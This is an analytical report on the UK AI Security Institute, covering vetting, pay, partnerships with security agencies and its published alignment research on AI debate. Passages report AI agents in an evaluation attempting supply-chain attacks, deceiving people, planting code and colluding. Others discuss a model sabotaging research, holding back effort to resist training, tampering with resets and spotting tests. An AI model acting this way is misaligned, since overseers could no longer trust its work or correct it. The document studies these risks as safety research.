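In late 2026 she can apply for any technical post on the general terms, which would include jobs such as those in alignment, model transparency and the misuse red team. BPSS should be straightforward, because the employer looks at the last three years of her work history and she has spent all of them in London. AISI could probably have hired her even in 2023. The UK government's *Baseline Personnel Security Standard BPSS Policy* (2024) allows employers to hire someone with limited UK residence and manage the risk.

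Her eligibility for the security engineering post is less clear. When applications closed in July 2026, she had lived in Britain for three and a half years, which was long enough according to the careers page but not according to the advertisement. She could have asked AISI to use its discretion. For most chem-bio posts she has to wait until 2028 or 2033, depending on which notice AISI follows. She can't take the reserved engineering post while she is a foreign national, however long she lives in Britain.

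Staff who meet the residency rule must still wait for vetting. The government aimed to complete 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). In September 2022, United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) completed only 15% of CTC and SC cases on time. Its worst month for DV was April 2022, when it completed 7% of cases on time. By November 2022 the figures had recovered to 36% for CTC and SC and 54% for DV, but the National Audit Office found that DV renewals were still taking 255 days on average.

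Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister responsible for UKSV, said in a written answer to Parliament that it had consistently met its targets since April 2024 (*Government Departments*, 2025). He had an interest in presenting it well, and the targets may have changed, because officials review them regularly (Jarvis, *Vetting*, 2025). If the targets have not changed, most people who apply for DV now wait about three months or less.

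A three-month wait is long enough to lose a candidate. United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) advises applicants not to leave their current job until they have clearance and a start date, so any notice period adds to the wait. Applicants for DV also have an interview, usually about three hours long, which may cover their money, drug use, political views and sexual history. According to UKSV, applicants who are refused clearance and have no job offer cannot appeal and may not learn the reason. Instead of refusing, officials can grant clearance with restrictions, or with a review of a particular risk after about two years.

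### Pay

AISI advertises total salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff. Each salary consists of base pay and a "technical talent allowance", which staff can spend as they like. Base pay rises with the grade of the post, and the allowance makes up most of the difference between AISI's pay and the usual civil service level. AISI also keeps these posts outside the government's pay framework for digital and data specialists, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI. The figures below come from its two undated chem-bio notices, which are probably the newest because they list the highest base pay.

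| Level | Total salary | Base pay | Technical allowance | Allowance as a share of base pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 | 59–84% |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 | 75–96% |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 | 66–82% |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 | 63–77% |
| 7 | £145,000 | £76,475 | £68,525 | 90% |

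Levels 6 and 7 have the same base pay, so their total pay differs only because of the allowance. AISI expected to hire most of its model transparency recruits at Level 4 and wanted its alignment manager at Level 5 or above.

The total ranges have not risen since at least May 2025. Base pay at Level 5 has risen 13% from £55,805 since then, but AISI has cut the allowance by the same amount in pounds. A new Level 5 recruit is therefore offered the same total pay as one in 2025, but the pension differs because AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary and nothing on the allowance.

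AISI advertises the same salary ranges for posts with and without clearance. A scientist who accepts DV, with its long interview and permanent limits on what she can talk about, earns no more than one at the same level who needs only BPSS. Equal pay makes it easy to move between teams, since nobody loses money by leaving cleared work, but it also gives applicants no financial reason to choose the posts that are hardest to fill.

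### The alternatives to clearing only some staff

Clearing everyone would be the simplest way to let all staff talk freely, but AISI would lose many of the people it most wants. Under the five-year rule for SC, the Brazilian researcher could not start until 2028, and most of the theorists the alignment team hopes to bring from abroad would wait longer. Government policy is also an obstacle, because departments are supposed to vet people only where it is necessary and proportionate, and the employer must confirm that the role needs clearance. It would be hard to argue that someone who works on mathematical proofs about honest AI systems needs it.

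On top of the cost of vetting, AISI would have to give the newly cleared staff secure equipment for reading SECRET files. Even then, they would not be allowed to see most of those files under need-to-know rules.

If AISI cleared no staff, it could hire from almost anywhere, start people as soon as the basic checks and any visa were complete, and let all its teams discuss their work with each other, roughly as a university laboratory does. But the chem-bio team would have to guess what the intelligence and defence agencies know about real attackers. Companies and universities can already test models without knowing this, and the 2023 case for a government institute rested partly on its access to sensitive knowledge.

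AISI could also borrow cleared people from the agencies, as it has done with an interim director on loan from GCHQ. One department can sometimes take over a valid clearance from another, but it has to decide for itself whether to accept it. Staffing a whole team this way would be harder, because the agencies need their own AI specialists and can call them back. Borrowed staff may also keep the habits of their home agency, which might make them slower to share findings with AI companies or outside researchers.

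Clearing only some posts is the best of these options for a body that does both kinds of work. AISI accepts a small pool of candidates and a long wait for clearance in chem-bio, where secret information improves the tests. It avoids these problems in alignment because researchers can do most of that work from published material. Other teams also benefit. The misuse red team, for example, could advertise worldwide in September 2026.

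The main disadvantage is that colleagues cannot discuss everything, and the limits mostly restrict what cleared staff can share. A cleared chem-bio scientist can read everything the model transparency team writes, but she may not be able to show that team a classified test she thinks a model has recognised. She could write a harmless version in the same format, but it might miss whatever gave the test away. She could also ask the security team for written permission to show them the test under the exceptional, supervised access to SECRET material that BPSS allows. That might work once or twice a year, but not for teams that work together every week.

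AISI's preference for CTC does not solve this, because CTC does not give access to SECRET information. It would be better to give SC to one or two people in each alignment-related team who advise chem-bio as part of their jobs, provided they have lived in Britain long enough. They could help with classified tests and tell their colleagues which problems deserve more attention, without explaining why. The other researchers would have to take that advice on trust, which is awkward in a field that depends on open argument, but they could still publish, and AISI could still hire them from abroad.

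### How failure would show

If the clearance rules are too strict, chem-bio posts will stay empty. The AI Security Institute said in 2026 that it would "hugely scale" the team's evaluations and research over the following twelve months, so unfilled posts would do real damage. Outsiders could look for signs of a shortage, such as posts that AISI advertises repeatedly or a reserved post that it later opens to other nationalities. Neither would prove that the rules are too strict, since a growing team also advertises often. The most useful figure would be the number of people who accept a chem-bio job and then withdraw or fail vetting before they start, but AISI does not publish it.

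Long waits are also hard to see from outside. When an MP asked in April 2026 for the longest time anyone had waited for vetting in the previous two years, Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, replied that the government does not disclose detailed performance data. AISI will know how long its own recruits wait, and a director could compare their average wait for DV with the 95-day target. If good candidates keep taking other jobs while they wait, AISI could offer conditional appointments, which government policy allows after a risk assessment, and new recruits could begin on unclassified work. AISI's advertisements make appointment to the vetted posts depend on clearance and do not mention this option.

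AISI would find it hardest to notice when alignment staff lacked information they needed. They might spend a year on a route to loss of control that the agencies had good reason to think unlikely, or ignore one that the agencies were worried about. Nobody without clearance could point out the mistake, and the cleared staff might not know what the alignment team was working on. AISI could check by asking a few cleared people to read the alignment team's plans each year and count how often they wanted to comment but could not. If that happened more than occasionally, AISI would have cleared too few people.

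No public source gives the share of AISI's staff who hold SC or DV, the number it has tried and failed to clear, or the cost of vetting. AISI also doesn't say whether it has ever obtained SC for someone with only two years in Britain, which would show whether its careers page or its advertisements describe its real practice. The advertisements can still reveal a change long before anyone publishes figures. If AISI began to ask for SC in ordinary alignment posts, people like the Brazilian researcher would be shut out.

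## Working with defence and intelligence agencies

A scientist with Developed Vetting can read a classified weapons report only if the agency that holds it decides to share it. AISI therefore needs other parts of government to share information before its clearances are useful. When Kyle renamed the institute, the government promised that the institute would work with Dstl, the NCSC, LASR and the Home Office. GCHQ was not on the list, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ and has since contributed to several AISI publications. Outsiders can confirm some of these links much better than others.

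| Partner | What the government announced in February 2025 | What public documents show | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | AISI would build on its expertise | Joint posts in 2025 and 2026; work on incidents involving AI agents | AISI on testing models, NCSC on cyber security |
| Home Office | A joint team on criminal misuse | A fraud study made with law enforcement; a protocol and a law on child abuse images | AISI on the research |
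| Dstl | Joint assessment of frontier AI risks | General statements about close work | Not stated |
| LASR | AISI would work alongside it | Some lists of LASR's partners include AISI, others do not | Not stated |
| GCHQ | Nothing by name | A seat on the advisory board; an interim director | Not applicable |

### The National Cyber Security Centre

AISI leads the government's safety testing of AI. The NCSC joins in where the work overlaps with its role as the national authority on cyber security, particularly on models with strong hacking skills and on how well their guardrails hold. Kate, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, who uses only her first name, described this division of work in an interview with Grant Powell for BCS, the professional body for IT.

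Two joint publications came out of this. In 2025 Kate and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI, wrote about schemes in which AI companies invite outsiders to report ways round a model's safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that they broadly welcomed the idea but wanted companies to fix known weaknesses first, define what counted as a success, and make reports easy to reproduce. They also warned that sorting the reports takes a lot of work and that having a scheme does not make a model safe. In spring 2026 the two organisations published advice on using AI for defence. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* summarised the advice, which covered strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating part of the response. AISI had recently published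 research showing that AI agents were getting better at realistic attacks, and the advice was for people defending against them.

The NCSC can also tell AISI what real attackers are doing. Kate told Powell that AI had mostly made attacks faster and more numerous, and that the NCSC had not yet seen a material rise in their overall sophistication. Defenders had quickly caught some attacks that seemed to be largely AI-written, because the attackers knew too little about the target systems. Such information affects how test results should be interpreted. In spring 2026, AISI found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic could get through a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than before, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the English version of Satariano and Mozur's report. A skilled human would need about 20 hours for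 the same attack. However, the NCSC is better placed to judge how many attackers could use such a model against an actively defended network.

Kate also said that testing has limits, because test environments always differ from real ones and nobody can check every capability of an AI system the way engineers test ordinary software. She concluded that organisations should build systems whose failures stay small.

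### Preparing for incidents with AI agents

In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had misbehaved during its own evaluation. The agents had tried to attack software supply chains, deceive real people, plant malicious code and collaborate with other agents (UKTN, 2026). AISI concluded that harm could arise even when nobody was deliberately misusing a model.

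Two months later the government gave AISI and the NCSC the joint task of looking at how it should respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which both bodies also put their names to. The government's reason was that such an incident could move faster and reach further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would work with them, and that many of the details were still undecided. Narayan, the AI minister, said the work would look at how to contain an incident and support the people affected, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026). He thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that AI would breach the government's own defences.

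Pairing the two bodies makes sense because the NCSC knows how to find an intruder in a network and shut it out, while AISI knows how agents behave when something blocks them and whether they are likely to have copied themselves elsewhere. But response work needs people on call, and anyone who joins a response team has less time for evaluations. AISI is small. Narayan (2026) put its technical staff at just over a hundred in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

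The plan also depends on someone reporting the incident. In March 2026 an MP asked how AISI receives systematic information about incidents with autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to AISI's work with AI developers, who may not know about an incident at a power station or may prefer not to report it. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the October announcement had brought "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even mandatory reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services. Until that changes, AISI and the NCSC may hear about incidents weeks or months late.

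### The Home Office and criminal misuse

The criminal misuse team was the most concrete promise in the February 2025 announcement, but AISI was still advertising for someone to lead it in July (UKTN, 2025). At about that time, the AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* set out the team's plan. The team would work out which stages of a crime AI could make easier, test models on them, and then look for measures that might help. It would use police-style role play, with experts acting as criminals, and anonymised records of how people use chatbots. AISI said that national security partners and serious crime experts in government "directly inform our approach", but did not name the Home Office there.

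The fullest public example of the method is a study of fraud. In the full paper, Mai (2026) explains that crime reports rarely include which AI model the criminal used or how the existing defences performed. Her team therefore built its own cases around romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, which it chose because they are common and do serious harm. In each case, the researchers asked a model for help over a series of messages, as a real fraudster might, rather than in a single blunt request. Mai, Gausen and colleagues write in *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios* that they developed these tests with law enforcement and policy experts.

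The AI Security Institute reported that most of the models behaved safely, but a determined criminal could still choose a model with weak guardrails or spread a request over several messages to hide its purpose. The study covered only text, although many newer frauds use fake voices, pictures or video. AISI filed the paper under societal resilience, so it is unclear how far the team announced with the Home Office was responsible for it.

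Work on child sexual abuse images has gone furthest from research to law. Kyle had named them as a subject for the new team, and the AI Security Institute's May 2025 agenda still listed them as an area it was exploring. In December 2025 AISI published a safety protocol with Thorn, an American child protection organisation, which Thorn (2025) describes as covering the whole life of a model, from the choice of training data to the sites that host the finished system. AISI also helped to shape a law that lets approved organisations test whether a model can produce such images, according to its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The UK government said when it announced the measure that the law gives the technology and home secretaries the power to approve the testers. Reports of AI-generated abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds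 such images and gets them taken down, had risen from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

### The defence laboratory

Much less is public about the risk assessments that AISI was to carry out with Dstl. In a later factsheet on AISI's testing, the UK government said that "defence science agencies" and the NCSC work closely with the institute to follow developments and build resilience. AISI also counts experience at Dstl or the Ministry of Defence as an advantage when it recruits chem-bio scientists. These sources don't specify which tests AISI and Dstl have run together, who led them or what the results were, and no joint report by the two organisations seems to be public.

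A ministerial answer from when AISI belonged to the technology department helps to explain why Dstl matters. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department does not set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities in other departments' areas. AISI's research supports those departments, which decide what to do. AISI can therefore report that a model has become better at answering questions about a pathogen, but other departments decide when that improvement is dangerous.

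### Why a weapons test needs cleared partners

Before testing a model, the chem-bio team has to know which kinds of help would matter. As an invented example, suppose a weapons project has five stages, and an attacker has a 90% chance of getting through each of them except the fourth, where the chance is 5%. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. A model that makes the first two stages certain raises this only to about 4%, even if its answers look impressive. A model that raises the fourth stage from 5% to 20% brings the total to about 13%, so it matters a great deal which stage the team tests. The team can learn a good deal about each stage from published science, but the agencies know more about real attempts.

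A chatbot can give a confident answer that would never work, or a correct one that looks odd to somebody who knows only the published literature. The team can't check an answer by following the chatbot's instructions, so it needs a person who already knows the right answer and which mistakes an attacker would notice and fix. Because that person's marking notes would show how to correct the chatbot's errors, they may be more dangerous than the chatbot's answers and need at least as much protection.

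Even if a model gives a correct and useful answer about a weapon, the answer may have little effect. Its effect depends on whether any group wants the weapon, whether that group can get the materials without attracting attention, and how well doctors and the emergency services could respond. AISI can measure what the model contributes, while other parts of government know about the groups, the materials and the defences. If an AISI scientist lacks the clearance to discuss these things, her partners can still draw their own conclusions from her results, but she won't learn whether she tested the right thing.

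The fraud study followed similar steps in a field where most of the material could be published. The researchers chose common crimes and built the tests with help from people who deal with those crimes. Anyone can read the paper and dispute these choices, whereas the choices behind a weapons test can be debated only among the few people allowed to see the whole test.

AISI also reports results back to the agencies. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI had run several exercises and briefings with national security partners to help them plan for new capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. He did not describe the exercises or say what the partners changed afterwards.

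### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

LASR's purpose is close to AISI's, and the overlap drew comment from the start. The government launched LASR at a NATO cyber defence conference on 25 November 2024, and LASR (2024) named the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the company Plexal as partners. In *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, the trade site Telecoms.com also listed GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl and AISI, and remarked that AISI seemed to cover much of the same ground.

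LASR and AISI differ mainly in emphasis. LASR studies threats to AI systems as well as threats from them, and it wants companies to turn the results into products. AISI concentrates on what the most capable models can do.

It is harder to tell how much LASR and AISI work together. LASR's *Open Call for Sponsorship*, issued to companies in early 2025, listed AISI among its current partners. The University of Oxford's list of LASR partners left out AISI but included the technology department, which AISI was then part of. LASR's website refers only to "the UK Government". When LASR announced a collaboration with the network company Cisco, the public partners were GCHQ and the NCSC. No public research seems to name both LASR and AISI. The documents do not show whether the government's promise that they would work together meant regular meetings or a real exchange of staff and results.

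### GCHQ and the advisory board

GCHQ's influence on AISI has come mostly through people. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven members of an advisory board, three of them from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security and a former entrepreneur and technology investor. The others included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. The Taskforce said it chose this mix because several of the risks touched on national security.

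This was a remarkable board for an organisation only eleven weeks old. The head of an intelligence agency could tell its alignment researchers which threats worried her, and hear from Christiano why a model might deceive the people who trained it. In 2024 the AI Security Institute, still under its old name, again listed Keast-Butler and Collins as members. The Taskforce did not explain how often the board would meet or whether it could change research plans, so its influence is hard to judge.

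Some of the institute's staff have also worked in intelligence agencies. The New York Times described a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers from the agencies, universities and technology companies. People who have worked in an agency know whom to ask for information and how to handle it, and their former colleagues are more likely to trust them with it.

### From Ilott to Beaumont to de Zoete

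Ilott, the first director, had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team before working at Downing Street. The Frontier AI Taskforce presented him as a team builder with "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project. It did not mention any background in intelligence. In autumn 2025 he became interim director general for AI at the technology department.

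His successor was Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* broke the news, which AISI confirmed only after the publication asked. According to the article, the choice appeared to cement AISI's focus on national security and would probably strengthen its partnerships with the intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Adam Beaumont* records that he helped lead the response to major terrorist incidents and advised on defence policy in London and Washington. Beaumont told Transformer that the government had to "resist false certainty" about what AI would look like in ten or thirty years.

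His first months only partly matched the prediction. The exercises with national security partners fit it, but he arrived late in the year, so some of them were probably Ilott's work. But in November 2025 AISI also agreed a research partnership with Google DeepMind, which covered how to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. That is alignment research, and there is no public sign that the new director, who came from GCHQ, tried to reduce it.

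In August 2026 Henry de Zoete replaced Beaumont. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Beaumont was returning to an earlier position at GCHQ and that Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in various departments, became chief strategy officer. It described de Zoete as a long-standing government adviser on technology who had helped to set up the institute and had founded the start-up Look After My Bills. The article did not suggest that AISI was moving away from security. However, neither de Zoete's nor Burnikell's published career was in an intelligence agency, so AISI had a leader from GCHQ for less than a year.

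Beaumont's return to GCHQ helps both organisations, because he knows what AISI can test and whom to ask. A director on loan from an agency, though, has a reason not to annoy it if they expect to return. There is no public evidence that this affected any of Beaumont's decisions, but the question would not arise with a permanent director from elsewhere.

### Is AISI becoming an arm of defence?

Khlaaf (2025) raised this objection, warning that superficial checks might clear AI systems too early. She knew the institute's early work because the Taskforce had named her in 2023 to lead its collaboration with the security firm Trail of Bits. She pointed to the AI companies that had recently announced plans to bring their models into national security work.

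The objection applies even if everyone in AISI acts in good faith. The chem-bio team needs classified information, and an agency can stop supplying it at any time. Staff who want to keep receiving it may choose questions that interest the agency and avoid those that would embarrass it.

The usual reply is that agencies need findings they can trust. If AISI wrongly told MI5 that a model gave little help to terrorists, MI5 would be unprepared, so an agency that wants warnings has good reason not to interfere with the testing. I find this convincing for threat assessment, which the government has said is the purpose of the partnership with Dstl.

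Working with an agency is harder when the agency wants to use the model itself. A department that has already decided to buy an AI system would rather read a mild report than a harsh one. GCHQ has a further conflict of interest. It breaks into other people's communications as well as protecting Britain's, so a flaw in a widely used model might be more useful to it unrepaired. AISI's practice of telling developers about the flaws it finds helps protect against this, provided that agencies cannot ask it to wait.

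The clearest signs that defence and intelligence agencies had captured AISI would be its staff working on military uses of AI, such as choosing targets or approving a model for the armed forces, or the Ministry of Defence funding such work. Softened findings would be harder to spot, but signs would include a public report milder than the version the agencies received, or a developer learning about a flaw long after an agency did. Capture could also happen more slowly, with research that no agency cared about losing staff year after year.

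No public evidence of any of these has emerged. The published joint work is about defence against hackers, fraud and child abuse. AISI has also published results that were awkward for itself and for companies, including the August report on its own agents. It released its findings on Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from the public, six days after the company announced the model.

This is only modestly reassuring, because The New York Times reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Any softening would happen in that private research. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see classified material, so it would be much better placed than journalists to compare what AISI told its partners with what it told everyone else.

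## Doing and funding alignment research in the open

Outsiders can check AISI's alignment papers line by line, although they cannot compare what it tells the intelligence agencies with what it tells everyone else. Its alignment staff publish proofs and arguments online, often with co-authors from universities and companies. Since 2025 AISI has also paid outside researchers to work on the same problems. Very little of this work would benefit from classified information, and an error in one important proof was corrected only because someone outside government read it.

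### A safety case built on debate

Developers train AI models partly by having people rate their answers. That stops working once an answer is too long or difficult for people to judge, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. One proposed remedy in AISI's 2025 agenda is debate, in which two AI systems look for mistakes in each other's arguments, narrowing the dispute until the human judge has only one small point to settle. Geoffrey Irving, who later became AISI's chief scientist, devised the method in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

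*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a long piece of code. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, and the second objects to a step that uses code from a library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library the company runs, which the judge can look up without reading the rest of the code.

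In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues, all at AISI, worked out what a company would have to show before it could rely on this method. They imagined a company using an AI system slightly better than people at most tasks to do AI research, and they wanted an argument that the system would not sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The company runs two copies. One discusses ideas with the staff but cannot run code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection, where it might spend 12 hours on a question that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back a report, and the company resets the data centre. The company trains both copies through debate and keeps training them while they are in use.

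To call this arrangement safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
- A system that plays the game this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
- The error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps holding debates about the system's latest work and retraining it on the results.
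- So few errors could not cause a disaster in this setting.

The last claim depends on how many errors the system makes in a single run. As an invented example, suppose the system takes 2,000 actions per run and makes an error in one of every 1,000, and that sabotaging a project takes at least 20 bad actions. The system averages two errors per run, which is too few for sabotage, but it would have the same average if it made 20 errors in one run out of ten and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues rely on retraining and resets to keep errors from adding up, and they accept that a system might interfere with the resets. Copies of the same system might also coordinate without communicating, because they would reason in the same way.

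The claim about correct answers is harder to defend, because people need debate for questions whose answers they cannot check. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process in which a judge assesses every possible argument and counterargument. They assume that this process would mostly find the truth, and they want debate to reach the same verdicts with a fraction of the work. Even the full process could fail. A debater might use a word in one sense in one part of an argument and in another sense elsewhere, and a judge who saw only the last part would miss the change. The process could also fail because some judgments, such as an experienced researcher's feeling for which experiment is worth running, may not break down into steps.

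The largest gap is exploration hacking. A system could resist being changed by not trying its best arguments during training, so that training never rewards them. Its developers would wrongly think it had learned the game. One possible check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater then starts losing heavily, it was probably holding back. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say nobody knows how to get a reliable guarantee. They conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques".

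The experimental evidence was also thin at the time. Debate had helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when both knew much the same. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) later reported experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped human judges revise mistaken judgements but did not help judges that were weaker AI models. This matters because the safety case relies on simulated human judges, meaning AI models that imitate people's verdicts. If a model copies people's prejudices but not their ability to change their minds, training will reward the wrong answers. Ten topics is not many, though, and a model trained specifically to judge debates might do better.

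Other researchers have criticised the approach itself. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers a debater that follows the rules and answers honestly but still leaks information through the transcript. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so their safety case would not cover such leaks.

Safety engineers have a different complaint. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for justifying a system after developers have built it, whereas established safety-critical industries use such cases throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly escapes this criticism because it covers how the company trains the system and supervises it afterwards, but it does not cover whether the company should build the system at all.

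### A flawed proof and its repair

Buhl and colleagues built their argument around a debate protocol, or set of rules, that Irving and his co-authors had not yet published. The protocol was meant to overcome the obfuscated arguments problem, a weakness of debate that AISI had hoped to get round in its 2025 agenda. The problem arises when a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into parts so that both debaters know one part is wrong but neither can find it.

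The standard example uses prime numbers. A computer can quickly test whether a huge number is prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer quickly factor one that isn't. Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into four ranges and says that none contains a factor, though exactly one does. Bob knows she is wrong, but the older rules make him choose one range to challenge, and he will probably choose an empty one and lose.

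In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed, Bob no longer has to find the mistake and only estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and she gains points only if she has the direction right. In the example, Bob would say that each range is 75% likely to be empty. If Alice picks one at random and says that 75% is too low, she gains 25 points three times out of four and loses 75 points the fourth time, for an average of zero. She can't do better because she doesn't know where the factor is.

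The paper has two main results. First, an honest Alice can win if she can break her claim into parts she can answer and the conclusion is not too sensitive to any of them. Second, for any dishonest Alice, Bob has a strategy that limits her average winnings and takes computing effort comparable to hers. However, the upper bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is 4,096 for four parts and more than a billion for ten, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time.

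Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how delicate an argument is by its stability, written ρ. If each part has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose a claim about a drug holds if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, an error in any one of them overturns it, so ρ is 50 and Alice may lose even if she is right.

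The protocol will therefore reject some true claims, which is safe but not always useful. Nobody knows how many questions in AI research have stable arguments. An honest Alice's guaranteed lead also shrinks as the debate gets longer. With ρ at 4 and five levels of argument, the lead is about 1/4,096 of the largest reward available in a single round, which may be too small to register in real training.

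The June 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one part is true given the answers to others) instead of the overall chance that each part is true. Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the mistake. They are now co-authors of the paper, whose corrected version is dated 23 July 2026. If the proof had been in a SECRET file, they could not have done this, and AISI would have gone on relying on a theorem that was wrong as stated.

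The same three researchers improved on the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob now wins at once if he can show that Alice's argument is too delicate. Otherwise he picks one of her subclaims at random, using probabilities that he calculates from the structure of the argument, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. If each claim has 99 parts and the argument is three levels deep, asking a person about every final point would take 970,299 judgements. A single debate needs one judgement and, when ρ is 4, catches a false claim at least one time in 64, so about 300 debates would catch it 99% of the time.

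Their guarantee is also stronger, because it holds for every question, whereas the earlier one held only on average, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same kind of problem if it treats the human judge as a black box, whose answers are available but whose reasoning nobody can inspect, so further progress will need a different assumption about the judge.

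AISI's own theorists had meanwhile asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step. Pointing to one of a million steps takes 20 bits (yes-or-no answers) and checking it takes three more, so the judge reads 23 bits. For a trillion steps, the judge reads 43 bits.

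This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions whether the saving holds with realistic debaters and whether it appears at all in debates between actual language models.

None of these papers needed secret information. The proofs use published complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, and the system in the safety case is hypothetical. A cleared colleague might help with the claim that a few errors could not cause a disaster, since one danger is that the system hides malicious code in its reports, and the NCSC knows a lot about malicious code. AI companies have most of the missing information, because they know how they train their models. AISI gets access to it by working with them, and a security clearance would not help.

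### The Alignment Project

AISI has too few staff to solve these problems alone, so on 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project to fund outside researchers. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund began with over £15 million. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, and the British public research funders UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors were ready to invest in start-ups.

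The £15 million, about $20 million at the time, was a large sum for a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest charitable funder and Transformer's own main funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

AISI judged the proposals in two stages, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Applicants had until 10 September to send a short expression of interest, and AISI planned to reply within a week. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal and budget with help from a "research sponsor". AISI promised decisions by 19 November. The project's advisory board included Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research.

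The sponsors made it easier for newcomers to apply, and AISI wanted people from fields such as cognitive science and cryptography who had never worked on alignment. But someone who has helped write a proposal is not a neutral judge of it, and it is unclear from the notice whether sponsors had a say in the final decision. A sponsor from the institute might also steer applicants towards questions that AISI already finds interesting. That may be an acceptable drawback in a young field, since even good ideas from newcomers are of little use if they solve the wrong problem.

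The awards became public in February 2026, three months after the planned decision date. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries, new money from both companies, and a second round that would open in the summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's web page *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason for the change.

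#### Two of the grants

One of the 60 projects studies whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them, a concern for evaluators. In February 2026 the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced that Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping had won a two-year grant for the work. The grant pays for five full-time researchers.

To answer the question, the researchers will need to know whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use and whether it then behaves differently. A fair method would be to give the model the same request twice, once worded like an exam question and once like a customer's message, and compare the answers. Comparing its behaviour in tests and everyday conversations would not be enough, because tests tend to contain stranger requests. The grant runs until about early 2028, so the full results are probably some way off.

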